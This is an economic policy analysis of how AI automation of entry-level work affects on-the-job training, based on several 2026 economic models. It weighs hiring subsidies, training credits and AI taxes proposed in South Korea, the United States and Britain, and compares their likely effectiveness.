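If AI does much of the work and training is worth no more than before, a $25,000 subsidy buys $20,000 of benefits for other people. A large gap can mean that the job is no longer worth doing. If AI doubles the value of training, a smaller subsidy buys twice as much benefit.

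Existing hiring subsidies are far too small to close a gap like this. The American tax credit paid at most $2,400 for most workers, about half of the original gap and a tenth of the new one. If 59% of subsidised hires would have happened anyway, as with Australia's wage subsidy for apprentices, a $25,000 subsidy would cost about $61,000 a year for each extra junior, slightly more than employing them directly.

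The analyst could also close the gap by accepting $35,000, so anyone arguing for a subsidy has to explain why juniors can't pay for their own training this way.

### Worse mentors, same number of jobs

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models one such reason. People live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. A novice learns by working beside an expert and becomes as skilled as that expert. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that nobody can fully write it down. A bank can't repossess it if the novice fails to repay a loan, so novices can't borrow to pay for it. Instead, they pay with their work by accepting lower wages from better experts.

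Wages can't fall below zero, however. A zero wage can represent very long hours at low pay, as in junior banking jobs. The best experts already pay this minimum, and more novices want to work for them than they have places for. Novices would pay for a place if they could. Because they can't, experts ignore part of what a place is worth to them when deciding whether to automate it.

Ide uses the model to show how this does harm, in an example with 100 experts and 100 novices. Each expert who produces anything needs 1.7 novices, so the best 59 experts hire all the novices. AI then takes over more of the tasks, and each expert needs only 1.2 novices. The best 83 experts now hire, and all 100 novices still have jobs, but the top 59 experts have places for only 71 of them. The other 29 learn from weaker experts who hired no one before.

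In the long run, the economy in this model grows each period by a factor of

growth factor = (novices per expert)^θ

where θ is larger when exceptionally skilled experts are more common. Ide sets it at 0.5, so growth falls from 30% per period to 10%. A period is about ten years, judging by the discount rate. Output first jumps by 68%, because machines are twice as productive as novices at the tasks they take over and because more experts are producing. After three periods, it is slightly lower than it would have been without the new automation, and the shortfall keeps growing. Whether society is worse off overall depends on how much weight it gives to later generations.

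A flat payment for each junior would be poorly targeted in this model. Every novice already has a job, and the best experts gain most from machines, so they would be the last to give up machines and go back to using novices. If the harm takes this form, a government won't detect it by counting entry-level jobs.

Ide suggests subsidising junior posts that come with good mentors, supporting apprenticeships or medical-style residencies, or taxing or limiting some uses of tools that automate entry-level work. The subsidy for mentored posts would be hard to target, because the best mentors probably work at firms that reject almost everyone, such as McKinsey, which accepts 0.6% of applicants. The government would be paying successful firms to hire graduates who already have excellent prospects.

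Automation could also increase the total number of novices needed, if AI saves experts enough supervision time to take on many more projects. In the example, an expert who needs 1.2 novices per project instead of 1.7 would have to run 42% more projects to train as many people. Ide thinks the evidence so far better fits a loss of good places, citing falls in junior employment at firms and in occupations that use AI.

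But nobody has tracked where the affected juniors went. Ide cites only press reports of graduates joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. The best related evidence is from Spain, where Arellano-Bover found that people who happened to get their first job at a larger employer earned more for years afterwards, apparently in part because they learned more there. This suggests that a first employer matters, but the study wasn't about AI.

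### The low-learning trap

In Ide's model, learning depends on who the mentor is. Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, make it depend on how many kinds of task people still do:

learning rate = δ × (all tasks − automated tasks)

Here δ is how quickly people learn from a given range of tasks. Workers who have learned enough become managers, who use AI to develop new products and services that bring new tasks for workers. AI therefore removes some tasks and helps to create others. Suppose an industry has 100 tasks and AI does 40, so people learn from 60. If AI becomes cheaper and does 60, people learn from 70 tasks when it helps managers add 30, but from 50 when managers add only ten.

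When there is a lot to learn from work, the same technology can lead to two outcomes. In the high-learning outcome, workers learn quickly and put off becoming managers. This keeps labour plentiful and the wage for a given level of skill low, so firms leave many tasks to people. In the low-learning outcome, workers gain little by staying and become managers almost at once. With few workers left, wages rise and firms automate more, which leaves even less to learn. Cheaper AI raises learning in the first case and lowers it in the second. At worst, AI does every existing task and learning stops, which Afrouzi and colleagues call a human-capital trap.

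In the model, firms have little reason to leave the trap because their profits are about the same in or out of it, while workers in the trap lose heavily. A single firm is too small to change how fast people in its industry learn, and it can't keep the benefit of skills that are useful to its rivals. A single worker can't persuade a firm to keep a whole range of tasks for people by offering to work for less.

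The best policy in the model is a tax on profits from automated tasks, combined with a subsidy at the same rate for "frontier maintenance". This is firms' spending on managers, and on the technology those managers use, to sustain and extend the range of things the firm does. If a consultancy launched a cybersecurity service, the subsidy would cover part of the pay of the partners who developed it and part of the cost of their AI tools, but not the pay of the junior analysts who did the work. A hiring credit would instead subsidise the analysts' pay, whether or not the firm had created anything new for them to do.

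The rate for both the tax and the subsidy is

rate = 1 − (1 − κ)^(η − 1)

where κ is the discount on workers' wages that would make firms take account of the learning they ignore, and η is how strongly the output of each task responds to its cost. With η at 4, the value that Afrouzi and colleagues use, a discount of 10% implies a rate of 27%.

A wage subsidy is a second-best policy. It would lead firms to automate less and create more new tasks, both of which help people learn, but also to produce too much of everything people still make. Putting a fifth junior on the same task raises output without widening the range of tasks, so it adds nothing to learning. Afrouzi and colleagues still prefer a wage subsidy to a general tax on AI, because the tax would also make managers' tools more expensive and so slow the creation of new tasks.

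The wage subsidy in the model covers every worker, as Sweden's payroll tax cut covered every young worker, and lasts as long as the problem does. It looks much cheaper in theory than in evaluations of real schemes because the model's government balances its budget with lump-sum taxes. These don't change anyone's behaviour, so paying for jobs that would have existed anyway costs society nothing. Real taxes discourage work and investment, so paying for those jobs is costly.

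In slides for a summer 2026 conference, Afrouzi and colleagues revised their results. An industry can still end up with high or low learning, but the outcome now depends on its starting level of skill. Firms' choices are inefficient only when AI is neither very expensive nor very cheap. Once AI is cheap enough, even a planner who counts the full value of learning would let it do all the workers' tasks, so subsidising junior work would be a waste.

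The case for intervention may hold only while the price of AI is within a certain range. A government can't use the model to determine whether the price is in that range now, because Afrouzi and colleagues chose their numbers to illustrate the theory and left estimating them to later research.

### Will employers still want to train?

AI makes a junior's work less valuable, but it can also make a trained expert more valuable. In Kellogg Insight (2026), the economist Luis Rayo describes this as a race between opposing effects on the profit from an apprentice. In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo work out when training is sure to survive. They divide the output of a fully trained person by the output of a novice who knows just enough to do better than AI. If this "expertise leverage ratio" is above e (about 2.72), training is at least as profitable as it was before AI.

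A simplified version of the bargain shows where e comes from. Apprentices can't pay for training up front or credibly promise to pay later, so the employer teaches slowly and profits from their work in the meantime. Suppose an expert produces $100,000 a year and the interest rate is 10%. An unpaid apprentice who could leave at any time will stay only if the amount they can produce grows by 10% a year. The employer's profit in today's money is then

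profit = starting output × ln(expert output ÷ starting output) ÷ interest rate

The employer's profit is highest, at about $368,000, when the apprentice starts by producing $100,000 ÷ e, or roughly $37,000 a year. Training then takes ten years. An AI that can match only someone producing $30,000 changes nothing. If it can match someone producing $60,000, the employer has to bring the apprentice up to that level straight away. That leaves only about five years of training, and the profit falls to about $306,000. But if AI also raises the expert's output above $163,000, the expert again produces more than e times what the apprentice starts at, and the profit is higher than before.

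If the ratio is below e, training may continue, but its survival is no longer guaranteed. A low ratio doesn't justify a subsidy by itself. Afrouzi and colleagues point out that the model includes only the expert and the novice, so it has no benefits to outsiders that a subsidy could reward. The ratio is more useful for judging where training is most at risk, which is in occupations where AI already does much of what a competent person does without making the best people much more productive.

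### Lost customers

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that, apart from any effect on training, firms automate too much because people who lose their jobs spend less and each firm bears only a small part of the lost sales.

In the paper's illustration, AI does the work for 30% of the wage, the worker replaces 30% of the lost income, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products. With these values, automating a $60,000 job saves the firm $42,000 and costs the industry $21,000 in sales. If the industry has ten equal firms, the one that automates loses only $2,100 of those sales. With very many firms, each automates twice as many tasks as would be best for the firms collectively, so owners lose as well as workers.

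Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on each automated task can fix this. In the ten-firm example, the tax would be $18,900, the part of the lost sales that falls on rivals. They reject taxes on capital income and a universal basic income because neither changes a firm's reason to automate the next task. Voluntary agreements fail because every firm gains by breaking them. Retraining and giving workers shares in the firm would reduce the problem but not remove it.

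They didn't consider hiring subsidies. In their basic model, paying a firm $18,900 a year for every job it keeps would give it the same incentive as taxing every job it automates. But the tax raises money, while the subsidy would also have to be paid for all the jobs that firms were never going to automate.

This argument gives little support to a scheme aimed at young people, because a 50-year-old who loses a job also spends less. The illustration also favours the theory, since few people spend half their income on the products of the industry they work in, unless the "industry" is most of the economy. The basic model assumes that owners spend none of their extra profit on those products.

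### Reasons for doubt

Automating junior work can make the economy poorer even when markets work perfectly, according to *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026). Suppose a profession pays juniors $40,000 and seniors $60,000, and AI becomes slightly cheaper than a junior. In the model, if junior pay falls to $36,000, senior pay rises to about $64,400, because cheaper junior work makes seniors more productive. For someone who values a dollar of senior pay at 67 cents today, the value of the whole career falls from $80,000 to $78,900. Some people will therefore choose work that needs no experience, and the economy ends up with fewer experts. If AI is much cheaper than juniors, the gain in productivity outweighs this loss.

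Nobody in this model is making a mistake that a subsidy could correct. Any policy that prevented the loss would hurt somebody, such as today's senior workers, who get the higher senior pay without having had the lower junior pay. A government might still subsidise juniors because it thinks the burden on them is unfair, but that would redistribute income between generations. Asriyan and colleagues find support for their theory in the spread of robots in the US. Industries where robots mainly took over junior tasks lost more jobs, their workforces became older, and pay rose more steeply with age. Robots mostly do physical work, though, so this evidence may be a poor guide to office jobs.

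Another objection is that AI may teach juniors faster than their seniors did. Ide cites a study in which customer support agents resolved 15% more problems with an AI assistant that suggested replies. But that measures how well people work with the tool, which may differ from what they have learned. Afrouzi and colleagues cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin, in which people randomly assigned to use AI learned fewer of the skills they would need to progress. Neither result shows what happens over the several years it takes to become an expert. Some junior tasks teach very little, and Ide shows that automating those raises output without slowing the spread of knowledge.

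New kinds of junior work may also appear. Spreadsheets took over clerks' arithmetic and gave junior analysts new work cleaning data and checking formulas. Ide cites an estimate that 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. In Ide's model, new tasks for novices speed up growth without any subsidy. A payment tied to existing junior jobs could slow the shift to new tasks by making it cheaper for firms to keep the old ones.

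The hardest question is whether the skills will still be useful once juniors have learned them. A subsidy for junior programmers pays off only if the economy needs senior programmers in ten years' time and writing code by hand is still a good way to become one. None of these models tests either condition. In the invented example's most favourable case, training is worth $60,000 a year in total and hiring a junior brings a net gain of $25,000. If later versions of AI make half of that training worthless, the gain becomes a loss of $5,000.

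## Which subsidies have governments proposed for an AI shock, and would they cushion it?

Few of the proposals so far pay enough to persuade a firm to hire a graduate, and most would also pay for things firms would do anyway. South Korea's package, the largest, could help if junior hiring recovers soon, but it does little to make young workers cheaper in the jobs that AI can do. The American bills pay mainly for training, and the British partnership offers skills and guidance.

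### South Korea's package

On 28 August 2026 the South Korean government adopted a youth jobs plan that named AI as one cause of weak hiring. It also blamed firms' preference for experienced recruits and the pay gap between large and small firms. Kim reports that spending on young people is to rise by 53.5% in 2027, from 28.2 trillion to 43.3 trillion won. Much of that has nothing to do with jobs. As Lee (2026) explains in *내년 청년 예산 43조로 54% 확대*, the total includes housing, savings, marriage and childbirth. The budget for youth jobs alone roughly doubles, according to Edaily's *청년 일자리 예산 2배로 푼다* (2026). "Youth" is also a broad term here, since Korean employment law counts people aged 15 to 34, as Mun (2026) notes in *A Tug-of-War?*

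The main subsidy, the Youth Jobs Leap Incentive, pays both the employer and the young worker. The best-known figure, a rise from 7.2 million to 18 million won per person, refers to the worker's payment. The table shows the 2027 rates from Yang (2026), *청년 취업 땐 지원금 최대 1800만원*.

| Who gets the money | Location of the job | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Worker at a small or mid-sized firm | Favoured areas outside the capital region | 14.4 to 18 million won over two years |
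| Worker at a small or mid-sized firm | Capital region | 4.8 million won over two years |
| Small or mid-sized firm | Any region | 7.2 million won over one year |
| Large firm | Outside the capital region | 3.6 million won over one year |

Firms get the money only if they employ the young person for at least six months. Large firms outside the capital region and mid-sized firms inside it become eligible in 2027, but only for recruits who have completed a government skills programme.

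People in their 20s earn an average of 2.3 million won a month at small firms and 3.51 million at large ones, according to Kim. The employer's payment is therefore worth about 26% of a year's pay at a small firm but less than 9% at a large one. At the top rate, the worker's payment adds 750,000 won a month, more than 60% of the pay gap between small and large firms.

The payment may persuade graduates to take jobs that small firms struggle to fill, much as a subsidy for apprentices filled empty places in Côte d'Ivoire. But it doesn't make a junior cheaper to employ unless the firm offers lower pay. A firm that has given its junior work to AI has no more reason to hire. When the payment stops after two years, the worker's income falls by a quarter unless their pay has risen.

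The government expects the plan to create at least 90,000 jobs in 2027. About 50,000 of these are the increase over 2026 in the number of places the plan supports, including internships that may lead to a job. This figure doesn't subtract places that employers would have offered without the subsidy. The other 40,000 are people the government expects to find work after training, which it says could take one or two years.

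Only about 26,000 of the places planned for 2027 are in the private sector, and 7,000 of those are in farming. Science and technology, culture and finance, which probably have more jobs exposed to AI, get 2,000 places each. If deadweight were 86%, as Cominetti and colleagues assume for Britain's Youth Jobs Grant, about 3,600 of the 26,000 places would be additional. At the 59% estimated for Australia's apprentice subsidy, about 10,700 would be.

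Kim reports that critics raised the problem of deadweight while the government was still preparing the plan. Kim also points out that about half of the public jobs are temporary, such as collecting unpaid taxes, and will disappear when their funding ends. Edaily's *청년 취업 지원금 두배 확대 고용 경직성 안 풀면 공염불* (2026) reports the criticism that subsidies and training can't create many jobs while Korea's labour market remains rigid and divided between good and bad jobs. Under an earlier scheme, the 800 billion won Youth New Deal, ten conglomerates help to train 100,000 job seekers. Financial News' *Government to Train 100,000 Young Job Seekers* (2026) questioned how much of that training would lead to work.

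South Korea's parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December, adding 4.1 trillion won to the government's proposal, as Oh (2026) reports in *2027 budget of KRW 825T approved* on the government's website. Parliament put extra money into job creation, but little of it seems to be for young people. Of the 208,000 jobs it added, more than 80% are public and 120,000 are for older people, according to Newspim's *추가 일자리 20.8만개 중 81% 공공* (2026). Money Today (2026) reported in August that the number of workers aged 60 and over had already risen by 231,000, while youth unemployment had risen by 1.3 percentage points to 6.8%.

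An earlier Korean plan, from June, does more to reward additional jobs (Choi 2026, *'지역 청년' 뽑으면 보조금 혜택*). Firms that receive large investment subsidies will get a higher rate if they hire more people and a further payment if they exceed their hiring plans, but they will have to repay money if they miss their targets. A company that builds a factory in the Daegu area, for example, will have to create a number of jobs based on the size of its investment. Among American states' hiring credits, those with similar repayment rules had better results. But a firm that builds a factory needs staff even without a bonus, and few of them will be junior analysts or programmers.

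### Training credits in the US

The SKILL Act would give tax credits to employers that invest in short courses at public colleges or in apprenticeships, whether by helping to design a course, offering internships or donating equipment. An employer would receive $2,500 for each student who completes the course and another $2,500 for each graduate it hires. The credits would be capped at $500 million a year, shared among the states by population. That would cover 200,000 students a year if the employers hired none of them, or 100,000 if they hired them all. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *The SKILL Act* justifies the bill by warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

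For a graduate job paying $60,000, the hiring payment covers about 4% of a year's pay. That is slightly more than the $2,400 maximum for most workers under the Work Opportunity Tax Credit, which had almost no effect on hiring in Wisconsin. The SKILL Act avoids one of that credit's weaknesses, because an employer that sponsors a course knows who has taken it. But some sponsors would have recruited from the same college anyway.

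The WAGES Act would give employers a refundable payroll tax credit for the wages and training costs of registered apprentices. It would also cover the extra pay that experienced workers get for mentoring, up to $10,000 a quarter for each mentor, according to the Office of Sen. Todd Young's *Young, Moran Introduce Legislation to Promote and Expand Apprenticeship Programs* (2026). This is the closest any of the bills comes to Ide's suggestion of subsidising junior posts with good mentors, but it wouldn't pay for the work that mentors have to put aside.

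The bill was not written with AI in mind. Its supporters include associations of builders, roofers, truckers, hotels and restaurants, industries where jobs are mostly less exposed to AI than office work. The bill could help young people who need to enter a different occupation, but it does little to preserve junior office jobs.

The AI Workforce Training Act would refund 30% of what a firm spends on teaching its staff to use, manage or build AI systems, up to $2,500 per worker a year. A firm would have to spend about $8,300 on a worker to get the full amount. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that eligible costs would include wages during training. The credit is for training people who already have jobs. It might help junior workers keep up, but it might also help senior colleagues do the juniors' work with AI.

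Congress had not acted on the training credit by 1 September, when *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) listed it among several proposals. The WAGES Act dates from 30 April. The main bills that Congress hoped to pass in its final weeks did not include a tax package, and any bill it doesn't pass by early January will lapse.

Osmonbekov describes two other American bills, one that would require large employers to report layoffs related to AI and another that would improve federal tracking of them. Neither would count the people most affected so far, because firms that use AI have mostly cut hiring and kept their existing staff.

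### Britain's partnership on entry-level jobs

In June 2026 the British government and industry announced a partnership to protect entry-level jobs. It will provide skills and guidance to help young people start careers as AI changes the labour market, according to Computer Weekly's *Partnership to ensure entry-level jobs for young people* (2026). Britain funds the hiring of young people through the Youth Jobs Grant and the Jobs Guarantee, and eligibility for both depends on how long a person has been out of work.

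Guidance can help one applicant beat another without adding a vacancy. In the French experiment, young graduates who received job-search help found work sooner, but mostly at the expense of other job seekers. A partnership with employers could do better if the firms agreed to keep a number of junior posts open. But such an agreement might not last, because in the Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model each firm would gain by breaking it while its rivals kept to it.

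### Public jobs paid for by a tax on AI

Representative Greg Casar and two other House Democrats introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act on 7 August. It would tax large AI companies to fund a new agency, the Work Protection Administration. The agency would give grants to states, cities, charities, unions and colleges to create jobs in housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026).

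While unemployment is 5% or lower, companies would pay a tax of 2% of the value of the tokens (the small units of text that AI models process) they sell or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is more. The rates would rise with unemployment. A company that runs a freely available model itself would pay the tax if it used the model to cut its wage bill.

The starting rates are too low to discourage automation. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustration, AI does a $60,000 job for $18,000. If the firm spent all $18,000 with an AI company that passed on a 3% tax, it would pay $540 more. By comparison, the tax they calculate for a ten-firm industry is $18,900.

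The tax would also raise little money for each job lost. If a public job costs $50,000 a year, paying for one would take the tax on AI that replaces 93 workers. Actual revenue per job lost would be higher, because the tax also covers AI that replaces nobody. Even so, a 3% tax on $100 billion of sales would pay for only 60,000 such jobs, while one percentage point of American unemployment is about 1.7 million people. The rates would have to rise very steeply to keep up with job losses.

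Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, argues that the tax will raise little if the predictions of mass job losses are wrong. That is only partly true, because revenue depends on how much AI companies sell. Sales could grow quickly because AI makes workers more productive, or AI could become so cheap that it replaces many people but raises little tax.

Card, Kluve and Weber found that temporary public jobs did little or nothing for participants' later employment, although Britain's Future Jobs Fund seems to have done much better. In Sweden in the 1990s, every 100 subsidised jobs replaced about 65 ordinary ones. At that rate, a scheme that spent $50,000 per job would spend about $143,000 for each job it added. Casar's bill could have the same problem if cities used its grants to pay care workers they would otherwise have paid from their own budgets.

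### Credits for redeploying staff

A Financial Times commentary, summarised in Traders Union's *U.S. tech giants face calls to share AI gains with workers*, proposed a credit for firms that move workers into new jobs instead of laying them off. The credit would cover up to 75% of training costs and up to half of first-year wages. Companies would fund it through a tax on AI use, a higher profits tax or the loss of tax breaks for automation. Firms would compete for the money, with priority for those that applied jointly with their workers, and would repay it if they broke their promises.

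The credit would cover half of a $60,000 salary, or $30,000, which is more than the $25,000 gap in the earlier invented example of a junior analyst whose tasks AI has taken over. No other proposal here pays a private employer as much. But the credit lasts only a year, and AI will still be able to do the work in the second year.

The larger problem is that a redeployment credit would pay many firms to keep people they weren't going to dismiss. Raymond and Dillon found that firms that adopted an AI coding assistant hired fewer junior engineers, but departures didn't change. The credit could even hurt new graduates if firms moved existing staff into vacancies they would otherwise have advertised.

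Making firms compete for the money might reduce this waste, but officials would have to judge what each firm would have done without it. The applications would also add paperwork, which may have put employers off Australia's JobMaker credit. Korea's approach is less ambitious. Choi reports that it will expand training for workers whose jobs change because of AI, so that they can move to new roles without being laid off first. In June it also relaxed the conditions of its subsidy for employers that keep their staff, according to *Government accelerates Youth New Deal, AI talent drive amid jobless growth* (Kim Yong-hun, 2026).

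### How the proposals compare

The table shows how each proposal does on four points. The American percentages are based on a salary of $60,000, and the Korean ones on average pay for people in their 20s at small firms.

| Proposal | Pays only for additional jobs? | Reaches occupations exposed to AI? | Size beside a year's pay | Requires training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea's incentive | No | Some, mostly at smaller firms | 26% to the firm for one year, up to 33% a year to the worker for two | Only for recruits at newly eligible firms |
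| SKILL Act | No | Only if colleges run courses for them | 4% for hiring, 8% including the course | Yes |
| WAGES Act | No | Few | Part of the apprentice's pay, plus the mentor's extra pay | Yes |
| AI Workforce Training Act | No, it pays for existing staff | Yes | 4% at most | Yes |
| UK partnership | It doesn't pay for jobs | That is its aim | Nothing | It offers training |
| Casar's public jobs | They should be new, but may replace ordinary ones | No | The whole wage | No |
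| Redeployment credit | Officials would try to check | Yes, but for existing staff | Up to 50% for one year | Yes |

None of the proposals passes all four tests. Those that require training mostly pay little towards wages, and those that pay a lot either go to people who already have jobs or create work in other occupations. Making the Korean or American hiring payments larger would not be enough by itself, because without a rule that the firm must grow, the larger payment would also go to every hire the firm was going to make anyway.

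### A mild and temporary fall in junior hiring

A hiring subsidy can work if junior hiring falls for a year or two and then recovers. The best model is France's 2009 hiring credit, which was simple, brief and cheap, and took effect the day it was announced.

Korea's package is well funded but poorly timed. The government announced the new rates four months before they take effect. If the rates apply only to people hired from January, firms and job seekers have a reason to wait, as French employers seem to have done when their apprenticeship grant lapsed in early 2025. The plan also runs until 2030, and a subsidy that employers can anticipate costs more per additional job than an unexpected one.

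The French credit covered only low-paid jobs, so a credit for graduates would need to cover better-paid ones. Graduate pay is also less rigid than pay at the minimum wage, so more of the money might go into higher salaries. Temporary public jobs and internships, like those in Korea's plan, could also limit scarring. They should go to people who have been out of work for some time, because many graduates will find jobs without help.

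### A lasting fall in some occupations

Programming is the most likely example. A $2,500 subsidy won't save a junior post that loses the firm $25,000 a year, and a larger one would have to continue for as long as AI can do the work. Since the skills juniors learn may not stay useful either, a government shouldn't try to restore the old number of posts, but it could reasonably try a small scheme for junior posts with experienced mentors and judge it by what the juniors can do afterwards.

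Most of the money would do more good helping young people into other occupations. The WAGES Act is the most promising of the American bills for this purpose, even though its sponsors designed it for the skilled trades. Australia's wage subsidy worked best in the trades, although about 61% of the apprentices there would have started without it. The number of apprenticeships also has to grow faster than the number of applicants. Otherwise, graduates who can't become programmers will compete for them with school-leavers who have fewer alternatives.

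Some young people will lose income while they change career plans. Wage insurance can't help those who have never had a job, but Korea's plan raises its monthly job-search allowance from 600,000 to 650,000 won and extends it to young people with no work experience. The allowance won't create jobs, but it gives income to young people whom firms have stopped hiring.

### A broad fall in demand for labour

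If firms need fewer workers in most occupations, a hiring subsidy becomes a poor way to create jobs. Cahuc and colleagues estimate that a permanent credit open to all firms costs the government at least as much per additional job as employing someone directly. Public jobs also don't depend on firms wanting more staff.

Casar's bill therefore addresses the right problem in this case, but its tax would have to be far higher, or the government would have to find most of the money elsewhere. The jobs would also have to last longer than the six months offered by British schemes, because there would be few ordinary jobs for people to move into. To avoid Sweden's losses, the government would have to choose work that cities and firms weren't already paying for. No evaluation has tested public jobs under these conditions. The Swedish and British schemes ran for a few years at a time, in economies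 where most people could still expect to find ordinary work.

Governments would also have little reason to favour the young. A subsidy with an age limit would mainly help 24-year-olds get jobs that 30- or 50-year-olds would otherwise have had, and all of them would need the income. Public jobs and income support open to people of every age would be a better use of the money.
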